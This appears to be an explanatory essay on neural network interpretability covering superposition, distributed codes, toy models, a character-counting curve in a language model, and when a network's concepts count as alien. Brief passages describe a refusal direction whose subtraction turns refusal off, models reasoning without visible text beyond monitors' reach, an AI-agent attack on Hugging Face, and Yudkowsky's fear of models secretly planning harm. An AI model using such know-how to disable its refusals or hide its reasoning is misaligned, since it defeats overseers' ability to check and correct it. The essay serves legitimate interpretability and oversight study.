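# Unfamiliar Encodings and Alien Concepts in Neural Networks

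## Neurons, features and concepts: what can be unfamiliar in a network

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers used in that arithmetic, and the people who run the procedure often cannot explain how the network reaches its answers. This can happen for two different reasons. The network may store ordinary information in a form that people cannot read one number at a time, which is an unfamiliar encoding. Or it may sort the world by distinctions that people do not draw, which are alien concepts. An investigator sees unexplained numbers in both cases, but needs a decoding method for an unfamiliar encoding and a new idea for an alien concept.

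### Activations, neurons and directions

Large language models, the networks behind chat assistants, have billions or even trillions of parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*. The parameters start at random values. The model then predicts the next word of a text, and after each attempt training adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely. Researchers can read every parameter of the finished model and record how each internal component responds to any prompt. These data are more complete than any neuroscientist has about a brain, but researchers still cannot use them to predict how the model will respond to a new prompt.

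A network computes in layers. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) writes a basic layer as a map from x to σ(Wx + b). The layer multiplies the incoming list of numbers x by a table of weights W, adds a list b, and applies a fixed function σ to each entry of the result. The resulting list is the layer's activation for that input, and a neuron is one coordinate of the list. An activation with n coordinates is also a point in n-dimensional space, and in a large language model n is in the thousands.

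Neurons were the natural place to start looking, partly because σ acts on each one separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings. It describes how Zeiler and Fergus found in 2014 that the early layers of an image network detected edges and deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Other researchers found single neurons in text models that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Many neurons do not have such clear roles, so labelling each one would not be enough to explain a network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) attributes the field's move to other units of explanation to the possibility that a network's representations do not correspond to single neurons.

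Two neurons are enough to show what this means. Suppose that a layer has to keep track of two features of a text, a feature being a property of the input that the network represents. The features are whether the text is in French and whether it is a recipe. The layer could give each feature a neuron of its own. It could equally well register French by adding 0.8 to neuron 1 and 0.6 to neuron 2, and register a recipe by adding 0.6 to neuron 1 and subtracting 0.8 from neuron 2. Four texts would then produce these values:

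| Text | Neuron 1 (a) | Neuron 2 (b) | French: 0.8a + 0.6b | Recipe: 0.6a − 0.8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English news report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French news report | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| English recipe | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| French recipe | 1.4 | −0.2 | 1 | 1 |

Neuron 1 responds to both French news and English recipes, which have nothing obvious in common. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, a term that describes the behavior but doesn't explain it. Here, each feature is a direction in the plane of the two neurons, French along (0.8, 0.6) and recipe along (0.6, −0.8), so both features activate neuron 1. The weighted sums in the last two columns recover both features exactly. A basis is a set of directions along which one measures the coordinates of a point. Moving from the neurons to the French and recipe directions is a change of basis, like turning a map until the streets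 run straight up and across the page. The coordinates change, but the points stay where they are and no information is gained or lost. The next layer of the network doesn't need a separate change of basis, because multiplying by W already takes weighted sums of this kind.

The example is easy partly because its two directions are at right angles, so neither feature affects the reading of the other. A network that represents more features than it has neurons, an arrangement known as superposition, can't keep all their directions at right angles, so each reading picks up some false signal from other features. A real network also doesn't come with a list of its directions, so investigators have to infer them from the activations they record.

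### When a network represents a feature

To read a feature out of a network, researchers usually train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from activations. In Levine's example, a network processes the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table", and a probe takes a weighted sum of the activation at the last word. If the sum is above some threshold when the subject is plural and below it when the subject is singular, the activation contains the subject's grammatical number in a form that a very simple classifier can extract.

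A successful probe does not show that a network represents or uses the property the probe decodes. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, imagine someone throwing block letters into a pond. With the right apparatus one might decode the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word, and nothing in the pond uses it. Experiments on language models give the analogy some support. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts a 2021 study in which Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a model's activations, measured the effect on its behaviour, and concluded that a probe's accuracy does not correlate with how much a property matters to the task. A failed probe is also hard to interpret. Belinkov (2021) observes in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers often take poor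 probe performance to mean that the property is absent, but it may be present in a form that the particular probe cannot compute.

To show that a model uses the information in an activation, researchers have to change the activation and see how the output changes. In Levine's example, a vector steers the model toward the plural if adding it to the activation makes "are" more likely relative to "is". Levine also describes a finding by Arditi and colleagues that, in several publicly released chat models, one direction predicts whether the model will refuse a request, and adding or subtracting that direction turns refusal on or off. Another method copies activations from one input to another. Millière and Buckner describe running a model on "The capital of France is" and saving its activations, then running it on "The capital of Germany is" with one component's activation replaced by the saved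 one. If the answer moves from Berlin toward Paris, that component carries information that the model uses.

These experiments also have limits. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers can sometimes change a model's knowledge of a concept by editing one place, even when there is strong evidence that the concept is stored in another. Barez and colleagues add that a direction that controls refusal may not be the model's only or complete representation of refusal.

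Millière and Buckner, following a 2023 paper by Harding, set three conditions for saying that an activation pattern represents a feature. The pattern must carry information about the feature, influence behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and be capable of being wrong. For instance, a pattern that represents French could arise on a Catalan text and lead the network to reply in French. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) turns the third condition into a test, in which researchers patch information about a property into the activations for an input that lacks it and check whether the model predictably mistakes the input for one that has it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions similar to the first two but drops the third, on the grounds that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself.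 For alien concepts, the second condition matters most, because a strange pattern that a probe can extract but the network ignores is not one of the network's concepts.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds the word "feature" applied to single neurons, to directions, to entries in a dictionary of directions that a separate network has learned, and to parts of a circuit. Definitions also differ on whether humans must be able to interpret a feature, and this difference matters more here. Millière and Buckner define features as properties that humans can interpret. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit of information" that need not have any natural human description, yet they introduce features as representations of human-interpretable concepts. Their formal definition then omits the human condition and requires only that the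 feature predict the concept and be causally relevant to it. If features must be interpretable by definition, no feature can be alien. Whether networks have alien features is an empirical question only if a feature is any property of the input that the network represents. Little evidence exists yet, and Barez and colleagues call the study of concepts that matter to a model's computation but do not fit human categories underexplored.

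### Encoding and content

The line "Uif usbjo mfbwft bu ojof" is "The train leaves at nine" with each letter moved one place forward in the alphabet. Anyone who shifts the letters back can understand the sentence. "The spin of the electron is one half" is already in plain English, but a reader who has never studied quantum physics can read every word and still not know what it means. That reader needs to learn the theory, because there is nothing to decipher.

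The encoding of a feature is how a network stores it, meaning in which neurons and in what mixture. Its content is the distinction in the world that the network tracks and uses. Philosophers make a similar distinction between a vehicle of information and its content. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) holds that the vehicles in a network are generally not individual neurons or even sets of neurons, and quotes Daniel Dennett's 1978 remark that the content of a vehicle must be "a function of its function in the system". On that view, one has to find out what the rest of the network does with a pattern to know what it is about, because the way the network stores it doesn't reveal this.

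Since encoding and content can each be familiar or not, four combinations are possible.

| | Familiar content | Alien content |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar encoding** | One neuron responds to the colour blue and to nothing else. A label is enough. | One neuron responds reliably to a class of inputs, and the network uses the response, but no human concept or short combination of concepts picks out that class. |
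| **Unfamiliar encoding** | Several neurons share the features "French" and "recipe". Finding the right directions restores two ordinary features. | Several neurons share a set of features, and some of these still match nothing people can describe after an investigator has found their directions. |

Both distinctions are matters of degree and depend on the observer. A mixture that baffles someone inspecting neurons one at a time may be easy to decode with a linear probe, and a physicist can easily understand the sentence about spin. A feature can therefore change category as tools and knowledge improve, even if the network stays the same.

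It is also hard to tell the boxes apart by looking at a single neuron. A neuron that responds to French news and English recipes may be mixing two ordinary features, or it may respond to a single property that they share and that nobody has ever named. The neuron's values alone fit either explanation. In the example above, we can tell which is right by also looking at the second neuron, because the two neurons together completely separate French from recipes.

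### Yudkowsky's two obstacles

The best-known statement of the fear that networks think in alien terms is in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, posted on the forum LessWrong. In item 25, he writes that nobody has any idea what goes on inside the "giant inscrutable matrices", and that graphs of where a model directs its attention do not help anyone who needs to know whether it was planning to kill people. In item 33, he makes a separate claim, that "the AI doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". He says nobody knows what GPT-3, a language model of the time, is thinking, both because the matrices are opaque and because "the stuff within that opaque container is, very likely, incredibly alien". He adds that it would not translate well into human thinking, even for someone who could see past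 the numbers.

Yudkowsky places the network in the bottom right-hand box of the grid. This is a strong claim, because it implies that progress in decoding would bring researchers little closer to checking what a system is doing. A perfect method for finding the directions in any network would resolve item 25. If item 33 is true, researchers with that method would have a list of isolated features that the network uses, but still couldn't tell whether it was planning to harm them.

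Yudkowsky offers no measurements to support item 33. The closest he comes to an argument is in item 32, where he writes that words "only trace our real thoughts" and that the parts of human thinking beneath the words appear in no dataset. A model trained on human text therefore has no access to the machinery that produced it and has to develop its own. This is a reason why a model's concepts could differ from human ones, but it does not show that they do, let alone on what he calls "a staggering scale". In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (August 2022), eight members of the team, speaking for themselves and not the company, went through his list and disputed the point about alien concepts, among others.

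People currently oversee AI systems largely without reading activations. Levine notes that current safety practice relies on the text that models write while they reason. Researchers used such transcripts to investigate the July 2026 attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Levine also notes that newer models are increasingly able to reason without writing anything down. If models write less of their reasoning, oversight will depend more on whether people can understand their activations.

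Opacity and alien content are separate claims, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other, and Yudkowsky's pairing of them leaves several questions open. How do networks come to store familiar features in mixtures, and how much of the networks' apparent strangeness does the mixing explain? What would make a concept alien, given that many ordinary distinctions have no name? Is a neuron that responds to unrelated things evidence about whether a network's concepts are human ones? After researchers have separated the mixtures, does anything remain that nobody can describe, and does the same remainder appear in other networks? If people have to check what an AI system represents and correct it when it goes wrong, is the more likely obstacle an encoding they have not deciphered or a concept they do not have?

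## How superposition and distributed coding store familiar concepts in an unfamiliar form

A weighted sum was enough to recover the French and recipe features from their two neurons, but networks can also mix familiar features in ways that are harder to undo. The relevant encodings are a rotated basis, a distributed code, superposition, and a curved or otherwise non-linear code. Any of them can make a single neuron respond to unrelated things, but only some involve superposition.

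### Four encodings

A rotated basis has no more features than neurons, and the features' directions are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. The French and recipe features formed a rotated basis. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, notes that misalignment with the neurons is enough to produce polysemantic neurons.

Features have a reason to line up with neurons only in some parts of a network. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that where no function acts on each coordinate separately, one could multiply the activations by any invertible matrix and build its inverse into the next weights without changing the model's outputs. Elsewhere, the network applies a function to each coordinate, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This makes the neurons special directions,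 so features tend somewhat to align with them, but often don't.

In a distributed code, each feature involves many neurons and each neuron takes part in many features. Neuroscientists argued about such codes long before anyone looked for them in language models. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) recall in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* that the "grandmother cell", a neuron reserved for one's grandmother, began as a joke, and that the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to pictures of her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow. The term "distributed" describes only how features spread over neurons, not how many features there are. A rotated basis in a wide layer is usually a distributed code, because a typical rotation spreads every feature across all the neurons.

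Superposition is a distributed code that linearly represents more features than it has dimensions. No rotation can give each feature its own dimension, because a space of m dimensions has at most m directions at right angles to each other. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an example from word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in many language systems. The vector for "tie" is roughly a sum of several components, and the most important ones lie close to words for two familiar senses of "tie", clothing and competition records.

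The word "superposition" has also had a looser meaning, which Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues trace to Paul Smolensky (1990) in *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025). Under Smolensky's definition, a system uses superposition if its representation of "A and B" is the sum of its representations of A and of B. Klindt and colleagues tested this by showing an image network pictures of an elephant, a pink ball, and an elephant with a pink ball. The activations for the first two pictures added up to something close to the activations for the third. The French and recipe example counts as superposition in Smolensky's sense, but not in the sense used here.

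A curved or otherwise non-linear code stores a quantity without giving it its own direction. For example, the tip of a clock's hour hand encodes the hour in two coordinates. The hour is easy to read from the hand's angle, but it does not correspond to a direction because no weighted sum of the coordinates rises steadily from one o'clock to twelve. A neuron that encoded only the horizontal coordinate would have the same value at one o'clock and at five, so it would appear to respond to two unrelated times.

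| Encoding | Features and dimensions | How to read a feature back | Superposition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated basis | No more features than dimensions, at right angles | A weighted sum, exactly | No |
| Distributed code | Any number | Depends on how far the directions overlap | Only with more features than dimensions |
| Superposition | More features than dimensions | A weighted sum, plus a step that removes interference | Yes |
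| Curved or non-linear code | One quantity may occupy several dimensions | Locate the point on the curve | Not by itself |

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes superposition as related to but distinct from polysemanticity, and as a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons. Superposition guarantees polysemantic neurons, because if a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must carry several. But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, since a rotated basis or a curve can also produce them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to the polysemantic neurons of a trained model. The cause matters in practice because a researcher who assumes a rotated basis will look for a better set of axes, but in superposition no set of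 axes gives every feature its own coordinate.

### A model whose features are known in advance

Nobody has a list of the features in a large network, which makes it hard to prove that the network holds more of them than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues avoided the problem by building a small model and choosing its features themselves. Each input is a list x of n feature values, where n now counts features. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model has to squeeze this list into m neurons, with m smaller than n, and then recover it:

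h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The activation is h, and column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that the model assigns to feature i. To compute x′_i, its estimate of the feature's value x_i, the readout takes the dot product of h and W_i, adds a number b_i, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, the sum over all inputs and features of I_i (x_i − x′_i)². The weight I_i is the feature's importance, which sets how much an error on that feature adds to the loss.

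Putting the two lines together shows where interference comes from. The reading for feature i, before the ReLU, is

|W_i|² x_i + Σ (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i

where the sum runs over all the other features j. The first term is the signal. The sum is the interference, and it vanishes only if W_i is at right angles to the direction of every other active feature.

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, two features that share one neuron. Each feature is independently on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0). The neuron stores h = x₁ − x₂, so the features point in opposite directions. The readout takes the positive part of h as feature 1 and the positive part of −h as feature 2. If only one feature is on, the readout is exact. If both are on, they cancel, h is zero, and the readout misses both. This happens with probability p², so the expected squared error is 2p². A neuron reserved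 for feature 1 would represent it perfectly but miss feature 2 whenever it is on, for an expected error of p. Sharing is better whenever p is below one half. If each feature is on for 5 percent of inputs, sharing reduces the expected error from 0.05 to 0.005.

Shi and colleagues show that without a non-linear step such as the ReLU, the best possible readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. With the ReLU, the explained share is 1 − p/(1 − p), or about 95 percent at p = 0.05. A linear probe would therefore do badly here, even though the neuron holds almost all of the information.

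Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in training. They gave a model 20 features and 5 neurons, and weighted errors on each feature 70 percent as heavily as errors on the one before it. A purely linear model always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The model with a ReLU did the same if the features were on all the time. As the features became rarer, it began to store more than five, in directions that were not perpendicular. The less important features overlapped first, and the overlap gradually spread to the most important ones.

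They then reduced the problem to two features and one neuron, and varied how important the second feature was and how often each feature was on. Training ended in one of three arrangements: the model ignored the second feature, gave it the whole neuron, or stored the two features in opposite directions. The change from one arrangement to another was abrupt, which they compare to a phase change in physics. Whether sharing a dimension helps the model depends mainly on sparsity. When sharing doesn't help, importance determines which features get their own dimension and which ones the model drops.

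### Five features in two neurons

Elhage and colleagues trained a model with two neurons on five equally important features, each active in 5 percent of inputs. The model arranged the features' directions in a pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Suppose the features are French, recipe, contract law, football and computer code, in that order around the pentagon, with French along the axis of neuron 1.

The model also needs a length for its directions and a value for its bias. Suppose a single active feature of strength 1 should read back as exactly 1, and its two neighbours on the circle as exactly 0. Let a be the squared length of each direction. The feature's interference with each neighbour is a × cos 72° = 0.309a, so the bias must be −0.309a to cancel it. The feature's own reading is then a − 0.309a, which must equal 1, so a is 1.447 and the bias is −0.447. The two features on the far side of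 the circle receive 1.447 × cos 144° = −1.171, and the ReLU sets negative values to 0. The model therefore recovers the single feature exactly, even though five features share two neurons.

When two features are on, the result depends on how far apart they are. French and recipe are neighbours, so each adds 0.447 to the other's reading, which offsets the bias. Both are correctly detected, but their readings of 1.447 are too strong. French and contract law are two places apart, so each subtracts 1.171 from the other's reading. Each then reads 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 = −0.171, which the ReLU sets to zero. Recipe, which lies between them, is off but gets 0.447 from each and reads 0.447 + 0.447 − 0.447 = 0.447.

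| Features actually on | French | Recipe | Contract law | Football | Computer code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French and recipe | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French and contract law | 0 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A contract in French is thus read back as a faint recipe. Weak features are also misread. A feature at strength 0.5 is read as 0.28, and one below 0.31 disappears. Training on strengths between 0 and 1, as was done here, favors a somewhat different length and bias. Elhage and colleagues report that in their trained pentagons, a slight negative bias cuts off interference and the directions change length to compensate.

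The neurons themselves look like this when one feature is on at strength 1:

| | French | Recipe | Contract law | Football | Computer code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1.20 | 0.37 | −0.97 | −0.97 | 0.37 |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.71 | −0.71 | −1.14 |

Neuron 1 responds strongly to French, slightly to recipes and computer code, and in the opposite direction to contracts and football. Its highest value, 1.57, occurs for French recipes and French code. A label for the neuron would be something like "French, somewhat culinary or computational, and not legal or sporting". The network represents only five familiar subjects, even though this label sounds alien.

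Rotating the pentagon by 18 degrees would align the recipe direction with neuron 2, and neuron 1 would stop responding to recipes. The readings in the first of these two tables would not change, because they depend only on the angles between the directions. So which features a particular neuron mixes depends partly on the pentagon's arbitrary orientation, but the features overlap at any orientation.

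This model has no ReLU on its two neurons, so no set of axes is special. Elhage and colleagues also trained models with ten features and five neurons, with a ReLU on each neuron. When the features were common, some neurons represented a single feature. As the features became rarer, the neurons shifted to representing several, and when the features were rarest, each one corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so each neuron then helped represent four features. Polysemantic neurons therefore appear even when the ReLU makes individual neurons special directions.

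### Why sparse features stay readable

The pentagon gives a false reading, like the phantom recipe, when two features that are not neighbours are on together. If each of the five features is on for 5 percent of inputs, independently, then 77 percent of inputs contain none of them, 20 percent contain one, and about 2 percent contain two or more. Half of the possible pairs are not neighbours, so roughly one input in a hundred produces a false reading. If each feature were on half the time, 81 percent of inputs would contain at least two, and the code would be close to useless.

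Directions in a plane overlap heavily, but a space with thousands of dimensions can hold a huge number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other. Two random directions in m dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√m, which is 0.016 for a layer of 4,096 neurons. An active feature then disturbs the reading of another by one or two percent of the active feature's strength, compared with a third or more in the pentagon.

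Compressed sensing, a field older than language model interpretability, studies how to reconstruct a long list of numbers from a much shorter list of measurements when most of the numbers on the long list are zero. Klindt and colleagues apply it to recovering features from neurons. If at most k of n features are on at once, the number of neurons needed is on the order of k ln(n/k). With a million features and 100 of them on, this is 100 × ln(10,000), or about 920. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so 920 is only a rough estimate, but large language models have thousands of neurons per layer.

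The number of features, n, enters only through a logarithm because the decoder mostly has to find out which features are on. Specifying which k of the n features are on takes about k log₂(n/k) bits, plus a term proportional to k. If 100 features out of a million are on, adding another million that are almost always off increases the number of bits only slightly.

This guarantee needs two things that a trained network may not have. One is a suitable set of directions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the problem with colours. They place red, green and blue 120 degrees apart in a plane. A dark red made of one third red then lands on the same point as a salmon made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue, so no decoder can tell them apart from the point alone. If every colour mixes at most two of the three primaries, salmon is excluded and each point stands for one colour.

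The other requirement is a capable decoder. The k ln(n/k) figure applies to a decoder that searches, for each input, for the smallest set of features that would explain the activation. A network's next layer does something much simpler. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 result by Garg and colleagues for a readout that uses one fixed weighted sum per feature. If this readout must work for every combination of k active features, the number of neurons must grow almost with the square of k. Doubling the number of active features then requires roughly four times as many neurons, compared with about twice as many for the searching decoder.

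Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse when the toy model's own readout, a weighted sum followed by a bias and a ReLU, correctly identifies which features are on. If the active features are chosen at random, it succeeds with high probability for up to the order of m/ln n of them. For the worst possible selection, the limit for the best-spaced directions is of the order of √m. A rough calculation explains the difference. Each active feature adds interference of about 1/√m to any given reading. If these contributions have random signs, they largely cancel, and k of them add up to about √(k/m), which stays small as long as k is well below m. If they all have the same sign, they add up to k/√m, which is small only while k is well below √m, or 64 in a layer of 4,096 neurons. The same worst case may help to explain adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly so that a network misreads them.

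These limits apply to storing features, but a layer also has to compute new features from old ones, which takes more neurons. Shi and colleagues describe work by Adler and Shavit on networks that take in on-or-off features and report whether both members of each listed pair are on. Storing N such answers takes a number of neurons proportional to log N. Computing them takes at least on the order of √(N log N) neurons in a fixed architecture that has a constant number of layers and limited precision and can be set up to compute the N answers in any order. For a million answers, that is thousands of neurons rather than tens, again without the constants. An estimate of how many features a layer could store is therefore an upper limit, and probably a loose one, on how many the network computes with.

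All of these results also assume that the decoder knows the directions. The network's weights contain them, but researchers have to infer them along with the feature values, usually by training sparse autoencoders. Klindt and colleagues argue that the autoencoders' simple one-step encoder prevents them from matching the recovery possible with compressed sensing. The network can use a code that the available tools fail to decode, even when every feature has an ordinary name.

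### How training arrives at mixed features

The standard explanation of superposition is that a network has too few dimensions for its features, and the toy model shows that this explanation works. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes the trade-off as dividing a limited capacity among features. Each feature receives a capacity between 0 and 1, and the capacities add up to no more than the number of dimensions. In the pentagon, each feature has two fifths of a dimension, so the five features use exactly two dimensions. Training allocates capacity where it reduces the loss most, so some features get a whole dimension, others get none, and under the right conditions a group in between shares dimensions.

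In this simplified model, those conditions depend on how spiky a feature's values are. Shi and colleagues report that sharing can be worthwhile only if the feature's kurtosis, a measure of how much of its variation comes from rare large values, exceeds 3, the value for a bell curve. Below 3, each feature receives either a full dimension or none. A feature that is simply on or off exceeds the threshold if it is on less than about 21 percent of the time. Most nameable properties of text are far rarer than that. Few passages, for example, mention chess or are in Portuguese. The exact threshold applies to one model with independent features and a particular loss, and Shi and colleagues warn against applying it to others.

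Features can share a neuron even when a network has enough neurons for each feature to have its own. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) summarises work by Lecomte and colleagues on how this happens. Training starts from random weights, so several features may by chance begin closest to the same neuron. Noise in training, or a penalty that rewards sparse activations, can then keep them there. If 100 features each settled at random on one of 1,000 neurons, about nine of them would share a neuron with another feature. Because neurons can become polysemantic by accident in this way, a count of polysemantic neurons cannot show that a network has more features than dimensions.

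Whether training also finds ways to compute with shared neurons is less clear, and Shi and colleagues recount a recent exchange that shows how easily an experiment can mislead. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 rare features. It did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the others, so they concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that the training target included a linear mixture of the inputs, and when they removed the mixture the advantage vanished. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on the clean task. With squared error, the network handled half the features and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which punishes large mistakes much more heavily, it handled all 100 imperfectly. Each feature used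 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron took part in 10 to 12 features. The task and the number of neurons stayed the same, so the loss determined whether the network shared its neurons.

Evidence from large models is more indirect. If features are spread evenly in superposition, their average squared overlap is 1/m, where m is the model's width. Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that a model's error should therefore fall in proportion to 1/m. Shi and colleagues report that the fit to publicly available language models gave an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, where the theory predicts 1. The agreement is suggestive, but it relies on treating each word or word fragment as a feature, and Liu and colleagues examined only the final part of the network, which turns activations into predictions. Other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent.

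Features in real text are also correlated, which changes their geometry. Two features that never occur together can occupy opposite directions with almost no interference. Features that often occur together may need more separation, or may point in similar directions so that each helps in reading the other. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Prieto and colleagues (2026) in which correlated features formed clusters and rings that resemble structures found in language models. A ring of overlapping directions can also be described as a single curve, and researchers have traced one such curve in detail.

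### A curve that counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, decides when to start a new line in text of fixed width. The model receives only a sequence of whole numbers, one for each token (a word or fragment of a word), so it can't see the margin as a person typing a letter can. It has to count the characters in the current line, work out the width from earlier lines, and compare the remaining space with the length of the next word. In one test prompt, the current line has 42 characters and the limit is 50. The word "tin" would fit, but the model would have to start a new line for "aluminum".

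Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages traced a twisting curve, something like a helix, and six dimensions captured 95 percent of their variation. So the model does not store the count along a single direction, even though a linear probe predicted it from an early layer's activations with an R² of 0.985, out of a possible 1.

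Gurnee and colleagues explain why a straight line would be a poor way to store the counts. The model must keep neighbouring counts a minimum distance apart to distinguish them despite noise. On a straight line, count 150 would then lie 150 steps out, and activations of such different sizes cause problems elsewhere in the network. Giving each count its own dimension would waste space. A curve that winds through six dimensions separates neighbours while keeping all the points at a similar distance from the centre, but it also causes interference. Nearby counts have similar activations, counts somewhat further away have opposing ones, and counts further still are slightly similar again, a pattern they call ringing.

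The extra dimensions also let the model compute by rotation. Attention heads are components that compare different positions in a text and move information between them. Certain heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with a matching curve for the line width, offset by a few characters. The match is strongest when the count is slightly below the width, which signals that the margin is near. Several heads use different offsets, because one alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. This would not work if the counts lay along a straight line, because a single direction cannot be rotated within itself.

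To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues erased the six dimensions. This substantially hurt the model's predictions only where the correct next token was a line break. They also took the prompt at 42 characters and replaced the average activation for 42 with that for other counts, and the model's decision about the line break changed accordingly. By the standard of the previous section, the curve represents the count because it carries the information and the model uses it.

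It is less obvious whether the curve is an example of superposition. Gurnee and colleagues also decomposed the activations into separate features and found ten that track position. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, for instance, and another between 45 and 65, and usually two are active at a time. Ten features in six dimensions have to overlap, so the count is in superposition when described this way. But the count can also be described as a single quantity that occupies six dimensions, where the simplest code would use one. Gurnee and colleagues treat the two descriptions as equivalent views of the same object. Whether a network has more features than dimensions therefore depends partly on which description an investigator uses.

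In either case the content is ordinary, but the encoding is easy to misread. Any single coordinate of a winding curve rises and falls as the count increases, so it could be high at 20 characters, low at 55 and high again at 90. Someone who saw only that coordinate would find no sensible rule for it. Gurnee and colleagues had similar trouble when they first tried to find the mechanism with probes and patching. They made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model does not store cleanly, such as a blend of the current position and the line width.

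T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeated the set-up on open models and again found features with hill-shaped responses to position. Automatically generated labels often missed these features' role in counting, perhaps because a feature that is active from the 35th to the 55th character of a line will be active on passages about every subject, so a search for a shared topic will not find one.

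## What would make a network's concept alien

To decide whether a network's concept is alien, we need criteria for when it is the same as a human one. Good criteria are what the concept groups together, which inferences it supports and what it is for. Where it is stored doesn't help, because networks can store the same content in different ways.

### When two concepts are the same

Suppose a feature in an image network responds to every wolf in a set of test photographs and to nothing else. If every wolf in the set is standing in snow, the feature may be tracking snow. Photographs of a wolf on grass and a sheepdog in snow would show whether it tracks wolves or snow, but the test set may contain neither. So comparing how a network and a person group things requires cases that fall under one candidate concept but not the other. The groupings don't have to match perfectly, because people also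 disagree with each other, for example about when a wide cup becomes a bowl. If a network disagrees with one person no more than a second person would, it is hard to argue that its concept is different.

Two concepts can also apply to the same things and still differ. Philosophers often use the example of "has a heart" and "has kidneys", which are assumed to be true of the same animals. The two concepts support different inferences, since having a heart implies having a pulse and having kidneys implies producing urine. Patching can reveal such differences in a network. If researchers patch in the pattern for "has a heart", a language model should become more likely to mention a pulse.

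The inference criterion becomes useless if every inference counts. A cardiologist draws hundreds of conclusions about hearts that a child doesn't, yet the two can talk about hearts. If they had different concepts, so would almost any two people, and every concept in every network would be alien for a trivial reason. Only the inferences that competent human users of a concept share can count, and deciding which those are takes some judgement.

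A network can have different goals from ours without having different concepts. A locksmith and a burglar both recognize a weak lock, but one wants to secure it and the other wants to break in. A system could likewise pursue harmful goals using only familiar concepts. What a pattern represents depends more on how the network uses it internally. If a pattern correlates with both wolves and snow, its effect on later layers helps to show which of the two it stands for.

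A network's concept matches a human one to the extent that it sorts cases the same way, including cases chosen to distinguish the human concept from its rivals, and supports the inferences that people who use the human concept share.

### Four grades of unfamiliarity

Concepts that fail this comparison can fail it by a little or by a lot, so it helps to distinguish grades.

| Grade | What an investigator would find | Example |
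|---|---|---|
| Familiar | An existing human concept matches. | Whether a subject is singular or plural |
| Definable | No existing concept matches, but a short definition in existing terms sorts new cases correctly. | Grue, explained below |
| Teachable | Nobody has a short definition, but people who study examples learn to sort new cases. | Possibly some of AlphaZero's chess plans |
| Out of reach | Definitions, examples and tools all fail, even for the people best placed to learn. | None established |

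Under the definition of an alien concept used here, familiar and definable concepts are not alien, and teachable and out-of-reach concepts are.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman defined the concept "grue" in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Given a future date t, an object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before t, or if it is blue and nobody does. Bleen is the same with the colours swapped.

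| | Examined before t | Not examined before t |
|---|---|---|
| **Green object** | grue | bleen |
| **Blue object** | bleen | grue |

Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two hypotheses make different predictions about emeralds first examined after t. A network trained on data from before t could have learned either concept, and its behaviour on that data would not show which.

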